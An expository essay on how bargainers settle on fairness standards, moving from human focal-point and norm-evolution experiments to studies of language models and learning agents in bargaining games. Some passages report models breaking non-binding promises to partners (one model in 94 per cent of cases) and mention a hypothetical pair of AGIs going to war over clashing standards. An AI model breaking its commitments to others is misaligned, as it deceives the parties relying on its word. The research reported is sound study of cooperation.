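In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tried to separate the effects of what each bargainer knew. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. Equal chances of winning would give them an expected $10 and $2.50, and a 20/80 split of the chances would give each an expected $4. The researchers told neither player, one player or both players the value of both prizes. In half the sessions they announced publicly who would know what, and in the other half they told players only that the other player might or might not know their prize.

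Isoni and colleagues report that agreements tended towards equal chances whenever the $5 player didn't know both prizes, and otherwise towards equal money. Whether the $20 player knew mattered much less. A likely reason is that the $20 player gains nothing by bringing up equal money, so it comes up only if the $5 player, who benefits from it, can see that it applies. This fits the earlier evidence that people favour principles that suit their own position.

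The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of pairs that failed to agree.

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew who knew | Players did not know who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

The worst case was when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the other player couldn't tell that she did. She could see a good argument for 80 tickets, but the other player couldn't check it and could easily take it for a bluff. When everyone knew who knew both prizes, adding the second standard raised failures only from 14 to 17 per cent. When players weren't sure whether the other side could see the second standard too, adding it raised failures from 8 to 26 per cent.

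What stands out also depends on familiarity. In a 1981 experiment, Roth, Malouf and Murnighan described the prizes in chips, and in one condition told each player how many chips the other could win but not what a chip was worth. The available strategies were the same as when players knew each other's cash prizes. Yet the players ignored the chips and divided the tickets evenly, according to Roth and Schoumaker's *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982). Isoni and colleagues instead describe a tendency to equalize chips, but Roth helped to run the experiment. Two games with the same structure can therefore have different focal points, which makes it hard to find the focal standard by analysing the game alone.

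### Focal points that someone made

Roth and Schoumaker tested whether they could create a focal point. Players with a $40 prize bargained against players with a $10 prize in 25 games, each with two stages. In the first stage, both players stated a demand. If the demands were incompatible, each player had to either repeat their demand or accept the other's offer in the second stage.

Suppose the $40 player asks for 50 tickets and the $10 player asks for 80. If the $40 player accepts, it gets 20. If it repeats its demand, it gets 50 if the other gives in and nothing otherwise, so it should repeat if it puts the chance that the other will repeat below 60 per cent. In general, for demands p and p′ as fractions of the tickets, the player asking for p should repeat if that chance is below

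(p + p′ − 1)/p.

The $10 player's limit is 37.5 per cent. If both players expect the $10 player to stand firm and the $40 player to yield, the 20/80 division confirms their expectations. If both expect the opposite, the equal division confirms them. Classical theory assumes that the player with the lower limit yields. Here that is the $10 player, so the result is Nash's equal split.

In the first 15 games, most subjects unknowingly played against a computer, which held out for equal money against some and equal chances against others. The subjects then played ten games against one another, and each could see how their opponent had recently behaved.

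| Earlier experience | Tickets for $40 player | Tickets for $10 player | Failures in 50 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer promoted 20/80 | 27.3 | 69.5 | 9 |
| No computer | 43.2 | 55.7 | 15 |
| Computer promoted 50/50 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 9 |

The ticket figures are averages over the games that ended in agreement. The differences between the groups did not appear to fade over the ten games. The groups with a shared history also reached agreement more often, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

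These results only partly support the argument that focal points stop the race. Shared expectations lasted and perhaps reduced conflict over standards, but the experimenters could choose which standard people expected. Roth and Schoumaker imagine a man who has always received 80 per cent because his opponents were secretly working for an experimenter. Anyone who later bargained with him and knew his record would be taking a risk by asking for more than 20 per cent. He has the same advantage as someone committed to demanding 80 per cent, although he never committed to anything. If records like his can create a focal point, each agent has a reason to build such a record early.

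### Salience when payoffs are unequal

Labels help players coordinate well when the players don't care which option they settle on. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich had pairs choose between options called X and Y without communicating, and paid them only if they matched. When matching on either option paid both players $5, 76 per cent of players chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time.

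Crawford and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that each player earned a little more from a different option. A and B have the same conflict over standards.

| Payoffs when the players match | Chose X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make players match less often than they would have by tossing coins. With that difference, players who would earn more from X, the salient option, were less likely to choose it than the other players were. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that paid them more. Another team later found that tripling the stakes made salience more effective when the payoffs were equal but not when the players' interests conflicted.

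These games look artificial, and people might rely more on salience in a game that resembles bargaining. In 2013 Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui put two discs worth different amounts on an on-screen grid, with a base for each player. Each player separately claimed discs. If they claimed the same one, neither got anything. In some games each disc lay close to one player's base, which suggested that each should take the nearer one. In others, the positions didn't suggest who should take which disc. The table shows how much of the available money the players could expect to earn, according to Isoni and colleagues.

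| Values of the discs | Each disc near one base | No hint from position |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Position still influenced choices under a modest conflict of interest, but its effect shrank as the gap in payoffs grew, and at payoffs of 10 and 1 it was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect was stronger with four or eight discs, where a cautious player could leave the ones near the middle unclaimed. Pairs of people deciding together also chose the focal option more often than individuals did.

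Conflict might be so damaging because people dislike getting the smaller amount. To test this, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng devised a later version of the game in which both ways of coordinating favoured the same player, by as much as 17 to 4. Players agreed more often than when each way favoured a different player. So people accept a lopsided result more readily when no alternative would suit them better. Conflict disrupts the focal point mainly by giving the disadvantaged player another outcome to hold out for, as B has when Kalai–Smorodinsky is the obvious standard and Nash is also respectable.

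Focal points did not recover in a 2019 experiment when players didn't know whether their interests conflicted. Players knew the two possible values but not which disc was worth more to the other player. They claimed the nearer disc less often than when they knew their interests conflicted. When neither player knew which disc was worth more to anyone, they claimed the nearer disc less often than when the values were equal. This weakens the suggestion that agents will settle on a neutral standard if they choose it before they know which side they will be on, although players in this experiment were choosing a disc and not a rule for many future cases.

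### Focal points when people can talk

Schelling expected focal points to matter in open negotiation too. He argued that in the last moment before a deadline, each side has to guess the other's final move, just as if they had never talked. In a 2014 study, the team from the 2013 study gave players 90 seconds to make and change claims that both could see. Players rarely left money unclaimed, and they looked for the least unequal division that used all of it. The positions of the discs affected only who got the larger share when there was more than one such division. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, many pairs ended up in games of chicken, with both players claiming the most valuable disc until one withdrew or time ran out.

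Talking can also create a focal point that favours whoever talks. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which the survey describes, two players tried to coordinate on one of two outcomes. One paid the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other paid the reverse. They reached the first player's favourite in 19 per cent of games. The share rose to 62 per cent when that player chose first, even though the second player didn't learn the choice. In a separate version, where the first player could send the second a non-binding message, it was 96 per cent.

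In that game, people almost always gave way to a nonbinding announcement. Neither outcome stood out beforehand, and people might resist more if they had a fairness standard to defend. But the result supports the premise that some counterparts adapt to whoever goes first. Going first seems to have worked here because it was the only thing that distinguished the players.

### When the same standard stands out to both

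In a 1992 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden gave two players four cards each from a pack of aces and twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and the players had to pool them and state separately how much of the money they wanted. When both held two aces, 95 per cent asked for £5. When one held three, the players could divide the money equally or in proportion to the aces each contributed, with £7.50 for one and £2.50 for the other.

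| Amount asked for | Players with three aces | Players with one ace |
|---|---|---|
| £7.50 | 12% | – |
| £6 | 24% | – |
| £5 | 52% | 48% |
| £2.50 | – | 33% |

(A dash marks an amount for which Isoni and colleagues give no figure.) If these players met at random, at least 17 per cent of pairs would together ask for more than £10 and get nothing, and another quarter would leave some of the money unclaimed. Many players with three aces asked for less than their contribution would justify, and a third of those with one ace conceded the whole difference. The conflict between standards was therefore milder than a race between committed agents would be, but it still broke an agreement that nearly everyone reached when the two standards gave the same division.

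The 100-unit example is similar. If A doesn't know that B has only 50 hours of work, equal hours is the only kind of equality that both can see, and they will probably settle on 50 each. Once A learns of B's limit, it can also propose equal fractions or equal shortfalls, both of which give it more. A is then like the $5 player who has found out about the $20 prize, because a different standard now stands out to A while equal hours still stands out to B.

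Keeping A ignorant would avoid this dispute by settling it in B's favor. *Fairness Has Less Impact When Agents Are Less Informed* reports that when sellers couldn't tell how much buyers valued a good, buyers who valued it highly made low offers, as if they valued it little, and the sellers accepted. More information doesn't always make agreement harder. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2022) found that it raised the rate of agreement when there was little to gain from a deal, but could lead to conflicting fairness preferences when there was a lot to gain. Agents that can read each other's source code would have the most information, and in an asymmetric problem they would see all of these standards from the start.

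## Norms that emerge from repeated dealings

Members of a population that bargains often can look at how earlier deals went, so they don't need to work out a fairness standard or notice which one stands out. If every B has always asked for 50 of the 100 hours, an A that demands 66.7 gets no deal, even if it binds itself to that demand. Some theorists expect populations to settle on one division in this way, which would leave individuals with nothing to race over.

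Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, traces the idea that norms emerge from repeated dealings to the philosopher David Hume, who compared conventions to two men rowing a boat. They pull together without having promised to, because each expects the other to keep pulling. The economist Ken Binmore, among others, has since put Hume's idea into game theory. He thinks fairness evolved because it helps people choose among the many equilibria of their repeated dealings. If he is right, a fairness standard resembles a rule about which side of the road to drive on. It works among people who share it, and an outsider can't deduce it.

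### Young's model

Young had already built a formal version in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), and Agastya's *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (1994) restates and extends it. The model has a large population of As and another of Bs. In each period, one A and one B meet at random and play Nash's demand game, in which both get nothing if their demands are incompatible.

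Before making a demand, each party looks at a random sample of recent demands from the other side. It assumes its opponent will behave like the sample and asks for whatever would get it the most on average. Occasionally it asks for something else by mistake.

If nobody makes mistakes and each side samples less than half of the demands on record, the population always ends up in a convention, where every A asks for the same share and every B asks for the rest. Any division of the whole pie can become the convention. Mistakes sometimes move the population from one convention to another, but some conventions take more mistakes to upset. When mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time in the convention that is hardest to upset, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

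### How information affects the shares

Suppose the convention is 50 hours each, and a few Bs ask for 51 by mistake. An A that sees these demands in its sample can keep asking for 50 and sometimes get nothing, or it can ask for 49 and be safe. Asking for 49 gives up one hour in fifty, so A gives way once one in fifty of the demands it sees is for 51. A party whose share is x gives way when the proportion of excessive demands reaches 1/x. Parties with large shares give way more easily, because one hour is a small loss compared with what they risk. Mistakes in the other direction have little effect. If a few Bs ask for 49, an A still does badly by asking for 51, because all the other Bs ask for 50.

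In the next table, each A samples 600 past demands and each B samples 300. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Convention, A/B | Excessive demands that make an A give way | Excessive demands that make a B give way |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 12 | 6 |
| 60/40 | 10 | 8 |
| 67/33 | 9 | 10 |
| 75/25 | 8 | 12 |

Six mistakes are enough to upset the 50/50 convention, because Bs look at less evidence and so change their behavior after fewer mistakes. The conventions around 67/33 last longest. In general, the stable division is close to the Nash solution with each side weighted by how much information it gathers. If both sides sample equally, they split 50/50. If A samples twice as much as B, it gets the same share that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give it, although nobody in the model has a view about fairness.

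An experiment by Gallo, described by Young, supports the prediction about information. Groups of six buyers played the demand game for 50 rounds against a computerized seller, dividing 17 tokens. Buyers saw some of the seller's past demands to the buyers they were linked to. In some groups every buyer had four links and saw eight demands at a time, the same number as the seller saw. In others, five of the buyers were linked only to the sixth and saw two. By the last ten rounds, buyers in the well-connected groups were demanding about 10 per cent more.

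Agastya supposes that one side may be better at grabbing whatever the two demands leave over. That side does better in a single meeting but worse in the long run, because it loses less by conceding and so concedes more readily. If B can recover half of what is left over and A none of it, equally informed parties end up near 67/33 in A's favour.

*Conventional Contracts* (Young 1998) models parties who each expect the other to insist on the customary terms. Over time, learning tends to select efficient contracts whose payoffs are near the middle of the possible range. When the parties get nothing unless they name the same contract, such models usually arrive at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but they arrive at Nash's solution if departures from custom are deliberate attempts to get better terms rather than random mistakes. A and B could therefore each find an evolutionary model that supports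 their favourite standard.

### Whether anyone can steer a norm

Young's agents respond to the past without trying to influence the future. This assumption is reasonable in a large population, where one agent's demands hardly affect what others see. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, consider agents that predict the other side's best reply and respond to that. Such agents sometimes gain, but the Nash solution is still the only long-run outcome if everyone is equally informed.

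Young acknowledges that in a small group, such as a village, a respected person may be able to move everyone to a new norm. Someone who controls many agents could do the same in a larger population. Suppose one firm runs 3 per cent of the As and makes them always ask for one hour more than is customary. Bs that get 50 hours give way when 2 per cent of the demands they see are excessive, and Bs that get 34 give way at 2.9 per cent, so the firm can move the custom from 50/50 to 67/33, one hour at a time. At each step, its agents get nothing until the Bs give way, but then every A gains.

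This works only if the Bs best-respond and no firm on their side pushes back. If both sides have large operators, the race over standards could return as a race to set precedents.

### Populations that settle badly

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated a simplified version of the model. Agents could demand only 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the pie, and each remembered what its recent opponents had demanded. Many runs ended with everybody asking for half. In others the population failed to settle on anything, in one case for more than a billion periods. Agents in these runs that had mostly met aggressive opponents asked for 30, those that had mostly met timid ones asked for 70, and hardly anyone tried 50. The average share was about a quarter of the pie, half of what equal division would have given them.

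Axtell and colleagues then marked half of the agents as dark and half as light. The marks had no bearing on ability, but agents could remember how each kind had behaved. In one run of 100 agents, agents of the same kind split equally with each other after 225 periods, but when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent took 70 and the light agent 30. Chance had produced the first few unequal deals, and agents then came to expect that split. In another run, the dark agents also dominated the light ones, who kept fighting among themselves.

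Equal division is the most stable outcome in the very long run if agents have long memories and the population is much larger than the memory length. But the time to reach it grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. Ten agents that each remembered 13 encounters took over 100,000 periods on average to escape from the state without a norm. Escapes from the class system were so rare that the researchers didn't try to measure them systematically. Software agents can bargain much faster than people, but they may also have longer memories and larger populations.

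An unequal norm does stop the race, in that a light agent that demands 50 from a dark one usually gets nothing. Changing such a norm requires many people to change their expectations at once. Young cites the end of foot binding in China, where imperial bans had failed. Reformers persuaded families to join societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The practice almost disappeared within a generation.

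### Different norms in different places

Norms converge more readily within a population than between populations. In Gallo's experiment, 11 of 13 groups settled on a customary division of 17 tokens after 33 rounds on average. But the buyers' share ranged from 9 to 14 tokens, so a buyer and a seller from different groups could easily have made incompatible demands.

Whether people settle on a single norm also depends on who meets whom. Young describes an experiment in which pairs of people tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. When anyone could meet anyone, one name had taken over by the 24th round. When people stood in a ring and met only their nearest neighbours, several local names emerged, with disputed borders between them. These players didn't care which name won, so people who do care about the outcome would probably find it harder to agree.

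The same pattern appears among Illinois farmers, whose leases often divide the harvest between landowner and tenant. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, Young and Burke (2000) predicted patches of nearly uniform contracts with abrupt changes between them, and found considerable support for this. According to Young's later account, more than 98 per cent of these leases split the crop 1/2–1/2, 2/5–3/5 or 1/3–2/3. Equal shares were customary in the north, while southern tenants usually got more. In one northern county nearly every lease was half and half, although the best farms were almost twice as productive as the worst. Farms with equally good soil often had different terms because they were in different regions. A northern landowner and a southern tenant could both sincerely think they were asking for the normal share.

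The variation is greater across cultures. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on Ultimatum games in small-scale societies, where mean offers ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamalera of Indonesia. An average offer isn't quite a fairness standard, since a proposer may offer more than he thinks fair to avoid a refusal. But if someone used to keeping 74 per cent meets a responder who thinks half is fair and uses graduated acceptance, their deals will fail about one time in three.

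### Learning agents trained apart

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when agents trained separately by two organizations meet. In the simplest of their bargaining games, two players do well only if they choose the same action. One action gives the larger total payoff, and the other gives more to the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to decide which action both take gives the largest product of gains, which is Nash's criterion.

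Some of the agents used a form of tit-for-tat. Each worked out a cooperative plan by maximizing a measure of the players' joint welfare, then punished opponents that departed from it. Agents trained together did well, and agents trained separately also cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining games, however, the separately trained agents did slightly worse when they had learned the same measure of welfare and much worse when they had learned different ones. In one grid game, agents punished an opponent's attempt at a fairer division as if it were cheating.

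The paper's norm-adaptive policies give an agent a list of acceptable measures instead of one. The agent starts with one measure and watches its opponent. If the opponent seems to be following a different measure, the agent draws again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour it recognises as cheating. In the simplest game, agents like this came close to the best payoffs available and failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. Results improved significantly even when only one agent was flexible. The test was favourable because each agent knew the other's payoffs and the researchers wrote the lists by hand.

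*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies a different kind of game, in which learning agents in two groups can help others at a cost to themselves, and norms decide who earns a good reputation. Agents that learned independently reached fair cooperation under fewer norms than the theoretical analysis had suggested. The researchers chose the norms, so the agents never had to settle which one to follow. Stastny and colleagues had earlier suggested training agents to discuss which axioms a bargaining solution should satisfy, and language models can at least attempt such discussions.

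### Exploiting an agent that adapts

An agent that adapts gives way to one that won't, and even two flexible agents that accept the same solutions can compete over how often they draw each one. Suppose A and B both accept either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and each draws one at random every round until they match. If each draws the two solutions equally often, they match after two rounds on average, and the two solutions are equally likely. If A prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky and draws it nine times in ten, they still need two rounds on average, but they settle on A's preference 90 per cent of the time. If B responds by drawing Nash nine times in ten, the odds are even again, but they now need between five and six rounds on average.

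The 2021 paper shows that some of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow Nash, which gives A 50. If A insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky against a B that follows Nash, A must then get at most 50, or A would gain by insisting. Likewise, if it is also an equilibrium for everyone to follow Kalai–Smorodinsky, B can get at most 33.3 by insisting on Nash. So when A insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and B insists on Nash, they waste at least 16.7 hours. An agent can avoid that waste by being more flexible, but this gives others a reason to insist on their own standards.

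The paper also defines higher-order norms, which are rules for adapting between norms. Two agents that shared one could use it to resolve a disagreement about lower-level norms, but agents trained separately may acquire different higher-order norms.

### Dealings that happen only once

Gallo's buyers took about 33 rounds to reach a custom, and they lost only a few tokens when a round failed. Kokotajlo's two AGIs, which met after years apart and went to war over their different standards, had no chance to develop a custom this way. When a single failure is irreversible, the parties can't use it to learn what the other side will accept.

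They could still use a norm that formed elsewhere. An Illinois farmer signing his first lease needs only to know what his neighbours sign, and two AI systems that had often traded for small amounts could apply the same customs to a large deal. This works if both sides come from the same population and the new deal resembles the old ones. Otherwise, each side can look for the precedent that favours it. When Alfred Winslow Jones invented the hedge fund in the 1940s, he took 20 per cent of the profits and justified this by claiming that Phoenician merchants had charged the same.

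## Whether language models trained alike share a standard of fairness

Two language models that have never dealt with each other may still have learned the same customs. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and different developers use much of the same writing. If models pick up an idea of fairness at this stage, they could share a standard.

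### From shared text to a shared standard

The argument that this would stop the race goes as follows. Models learn from largely the same text, so they acquire the same idea of fairness. That idea gives one answer even when the two sides are in different positions, as A and B are in the 100-unit example. It survives both the later training that shapes a model's conduct and an instruction to get the best deal for a client. Each model also knows that all this is true of the other. Otherwise, A might hold the same standard as B and still ask for more, because it thinks B may give way.

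The least doubtful part of the argument is that the models learn from shared text, which seems to give them similar abilities. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. On games that reward matching the other player, their scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso thinks the models reason alike because they all learned from the same formal and logical material.

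The text that language models train on contains arguments for both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and its evidence of how people behave is also mixed. In Nydegger and Owen's 1975 experiment, students split the dollar evenly, as B would want. But *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites experimental evidence that people in real settings prefer something closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky, which favors A. Two models trained on this text could learn different standards of fairness, or no settled one.

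### The claim that fairness comes from pretraining

Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, presents the first half of the argument as an established finding, writing that Bhattacharya and colleagues showed that fairness in language-model bargaining emerges from pretraining, without any explicit guarantee.

The original, *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), is a six-page conference paper that presents interactive tests based on two games, the one-shot Ultimatum game and an open-ended version of Nash bargaining. Such games show how a finished model bargains. Finding out where that behavior comes from would also require testing the same model before its later training, and Singh mentions no such comparison. Elsewhere he cites the same paper for a different finding, that models still struggle with commitment and legitimacy when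 the stakes are high. The claim about pretraining is plausible but safer to treat as a hypothesis.

Affonso's results are evidence against a strong version of the claim that models trained alike share a standard of fairness. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over a similar period. Successive models from one developer presumably learn from overlapping text, so later training probably explains much of the change.

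The 48-fold gap between models shows that they differ in how readily they cooperate, but not whether they would call the same division fair. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious fair outcome, and a model may defect even if it can identify that outcome. Affonso also found that a model's rate of cooperation did not predict the size of its demands in bargaining.

### Equal splits in symmetric games

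A model that offers half of a sum that both sides value alike could be following the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or equal-gain solution, or it could be repeating the best-known answer to a famous puzzle. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used prompts to induce sadness or disgust in models before showing them unfair offers in the Ultimatum game. Most of the models then rejected more offers, as people do. The paper suggests that this similarity to people may reflect how widely the game has been studied and how well the training text covers it.

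Models don't fully agree on what share is fair. In Affonso's tests, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the sum in the Ultimatum game, where people offer 40 per cent on average. In Nash's demand game they asked for 32 to 41 per cent. OpenAI's newest models offered less and asked for more. When models from different developers played each other, average demands clustered between 32 and 51 per cent. Two demands in that range would rarely add up to much more than the whole sum, but two demands of 41 per cent would leave 18 per cent unclaimed. The figures for individual models are rough, because the nine most capable models played each game only once against each scripted opponent.

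A fairness standard also needs someone to enforce it, and many models seem unwilling to. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models with human subjects. As responders in the Ultimatum game, all but DeepSeek would accept less than people would, and GPT accepted as little as a dollar in all 100 simulations. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found similar behavior in a trading game that 216 people also played, where language models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted.

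A best-responding proposer who knew that GPT accepts any offer would offer it a dollar. A model that offers half and accepts anything may be generous, but it gives other players no reason to adopt its standard, so in the game over standards it is one of the players that adapt.

### Dividing things that people value differently

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing a dispute like the one between A and B. They asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest way to divide a few indivisible objects among people who valued them differently. The problems came from Herreiner and Puppe's 2007 experiment with human participants, and each model answered each problem 100 times.

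In one of the researchers' examples of how fairness standards diverge, the first person values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third object | First object | 35, 35 | Equal values, with one object left over |
| First object | Second and third | 45, 65 | The most for whoever gets less |
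| First and third | Second object | 80, 40 | The largest total |

If nobody can divide objects or hold a lottery, the last row also has the largest product of gains, 3,200 against 2,925 for the middle row, so it is the Nash solution. Each person's best possible result is 100. The middle row would be the solution under a rule similar to Kalai–Smorodinsky, which maximizes the smaller of the two people's fractions of that best result.

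Across all the problems, people most often proposed a division that gave everyone exactly the same value, which the models seldom did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly proposed efficient divisions, Llama 3 70B most often chose the one with the largest total value, and Gemini 1.5 Pro most often chose one that left nobody envying anyone else's objects. Each model was also far from consistent, as its most common answer made up no more than 31 per cent of its responses.

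How the researchers asked the question mattered even more. In one problem, only one division gave everyone the same value. The middle column below shows how often each respondent proposed it, and the right-hand column shows how often the models picked an equal-value division from a menu. The menu figures for GPT-4o and Claude are for the same problem, while those for the other two cover all the menu problems.

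| | Proposed the equal division | Chose an equal division from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.6% | – |
| GPT-4o | 1% | Over 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | Over 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | Under 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | Under 1% |

When choosing from a menu of options, the four models split into two groups. GPT-4o and Claude preferred equality, while Gemini most often picked the largest total, even when that left large differences between people. GPT-4o still preferred equality in the example with three objects, where the equal division gives each person 35 but another would give them 45 and 65.

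Some of the disagreement looks like error. The models often assigned objects one at a time to whoever valued each most, miscalculated, or misapplied the definition of fairness they had just given. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but that would not settle which definition to use. The answers also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or listed the objects in another order. Telling a model how many people had chosen each option changed which one it preferred. That might help two models coordinate if both received the same figures, but it also lets whoever writes the prompt influence the choice.

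Hosseini and Khanna also made the model one of the recipients. All four models changed their answers when they had a stake in the outcome, while people hardly changed theirs. In some positions the models favoured themselves, and in others they gave up value to benefit the other recipients. A model in A's position may therefore not give the answer it would have given as an outsider, but the argument from shared training depends on the two answers being the same.

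### Bargaining over prices

In negotiations over a price, the zone of possible agreement runs from the least the seller will take to the most the buyer will pay. If those are 40 and 60, splitting the gain equally gives a price of 50. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared human negotiators with four leading models and found that the models tended to anchor at the ends of the zone whatever leverage each side had, while people adjusted to the situation. More capable models did not negotiate better.

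*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) tested several leading models in three multi-turn games (a sale, a version of the Ultimatum game and an exchange of resources) to see whether better general reasoning leads models towards the same unbiased way of negotiating. The results count against that. They are only modest evidence against the hope that capable agents will all work out one standard of fairness, since models could haggle differently and still agree about which deal was fair.

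### Contracts that models write for themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let models bind themselves. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a small board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. Red starts with red chips, Blue with blue ones, and each also has two green chips, so a player may need the other's help to get across. Finishing earns 20 points and each leftover chip earns 5. The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing makes them keep their promises. On average they broke about a third of them. Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 per cent.

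Before the game starts, the players can also negotiate a contract. In one version, the contract lists the squares that each player will pay for, and a program enforces it. In another, the conversation is the contract, and a separate model decides which moves it covers. In a third, the players agree to transfer up to 20 points when someone finishes. Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards, including 40 where Red could finish alone and Blue could not.

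Those 40 boards resemble the dispute between A and B. Red can score 70 points without a deal, while Blue scores nothing. If they cooperate, they can score 140 together. Equal totals would give each 70, so Red would gain nothing by helping. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gain solutions, applied to the game's scoring rules, all split the extra 70 points evenly, which gives Red 105 and Blue 35. A points contract can't move more than 20 points, so the nearest it can get is 90 for Red and 50 for Blue.

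Which of these the models approached depended on the kind of contract. When they bargained over squares, 49 per cent of contracts on the unequal boards gave both players the same number. The weaker player scored 68 per cent more than it did without a contract, and the stronger player did no better than before. When they bargained over points, only one player received any points on 39 per cent of boards, and the two Qwen models reached such one-sided terms in 74 per cent of cases on the unequal boards. These terms are not necessarily unfair, because the standard bargaining solutions recommend a transfer from Blue to Red.

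The same models on the same boards leaned towards different standards when the units changed, much as the students in 1975 departed from Nash's solution when they divided chips worth different amounts. Wyse and colleagues suggest more simply that the models may have settled on equal numbers because they could not find anything better, since finding a favourable contract over squares requires planning a route as well as bargaining.

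The study also bears on whether insistence benefits the player who insists. In points contracts where Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on an unequal board, it received an average of 7.4 points more than it gave. Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74 per cent of its contracts, compared with 39 per cent for the other models, but it accepted fewer contracts, 67 per cent compared with an average of 86 per cent.

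Every model in the study played only against a copy of itself. Because two copies have had exactly the same training, this is the easiest test for the shared-training argument to pass, and a high rate of agreement between them is weak evidence that models from different developers would agree.

### Commitments that bind only when everyone agrees

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), agents play a three-stage game and learn by trial and error when to commit. Each agent announces what it proposes to do, then every agent sees the proposals and decides whether to commit to them. If all commit, the environment makes them carry out their proposals; otherwise, each is free to act as it likes.

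In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this turns mutual cooperation into an equilibrium that both players prefer to mutual defection. The agents, which maximize only their own rewards, learned faster and earned more than agents trained by several other methods. They are not language models and had no human text to learn fairness from, so the experiment can't show whether shared training produces a shared standard of fairness.

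The protocol removes one way of racing, because no agent can use it to bind itself alone, but it doesn't determine what the agents propose. Both the 50/50 and the 66.7/33.3 divisions of the 100 hours are better than no deal, so two agents could commit to either. An agent could still decide beforehand to decline every proposal that gives it less than 66.7 hours. The training method also lets each agent take into account how its proposals affect the other's willingness to commit. In a game with several efficient deals, an agent might use this to learn how little the other will accept.

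### Training for reward and serving a client

Developers will often want a negotiating agent to win good terms, and Singh recounts two earlier experiments with training that rewards this. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained agents on human conversations about dividing a few objects, and the agents reached roughly balanced deals. When the team trained them further to maximise their own score, the balance disappeared. In 2023, Chawla and colleagues found that selfish training does not always have this effect, and that a suitable training curriculum can bring back nearly equal outcomes. Both teams used much simpler agents than today's models, but their results suggest that a sense of fairness learned from human text can be lost and recovered, depending on choices that each developer makes separately.

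Instructions can have a similar effect without retraining. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports 2,700 simulated Ultimatum games in which researchers gave each player a greedy, fair or selfless outlook. It also tests four more recent models. As a greedy proposer, Claude Opus 4.8 offered an even split to fair or greedy responders but kept 89 to 90 per cent when the responder was selfless.

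The model's even split looks more like a best response to somebody who might refuse anything less than a standard it brought from its training, which should have led it to offer everyone the same. The game over standards gives A a reason to insist on Kalai–Smorodinsky when B will adapt and to settle for Nash when B won't. The other three models did not all follow this pattern, so it may not be typical.

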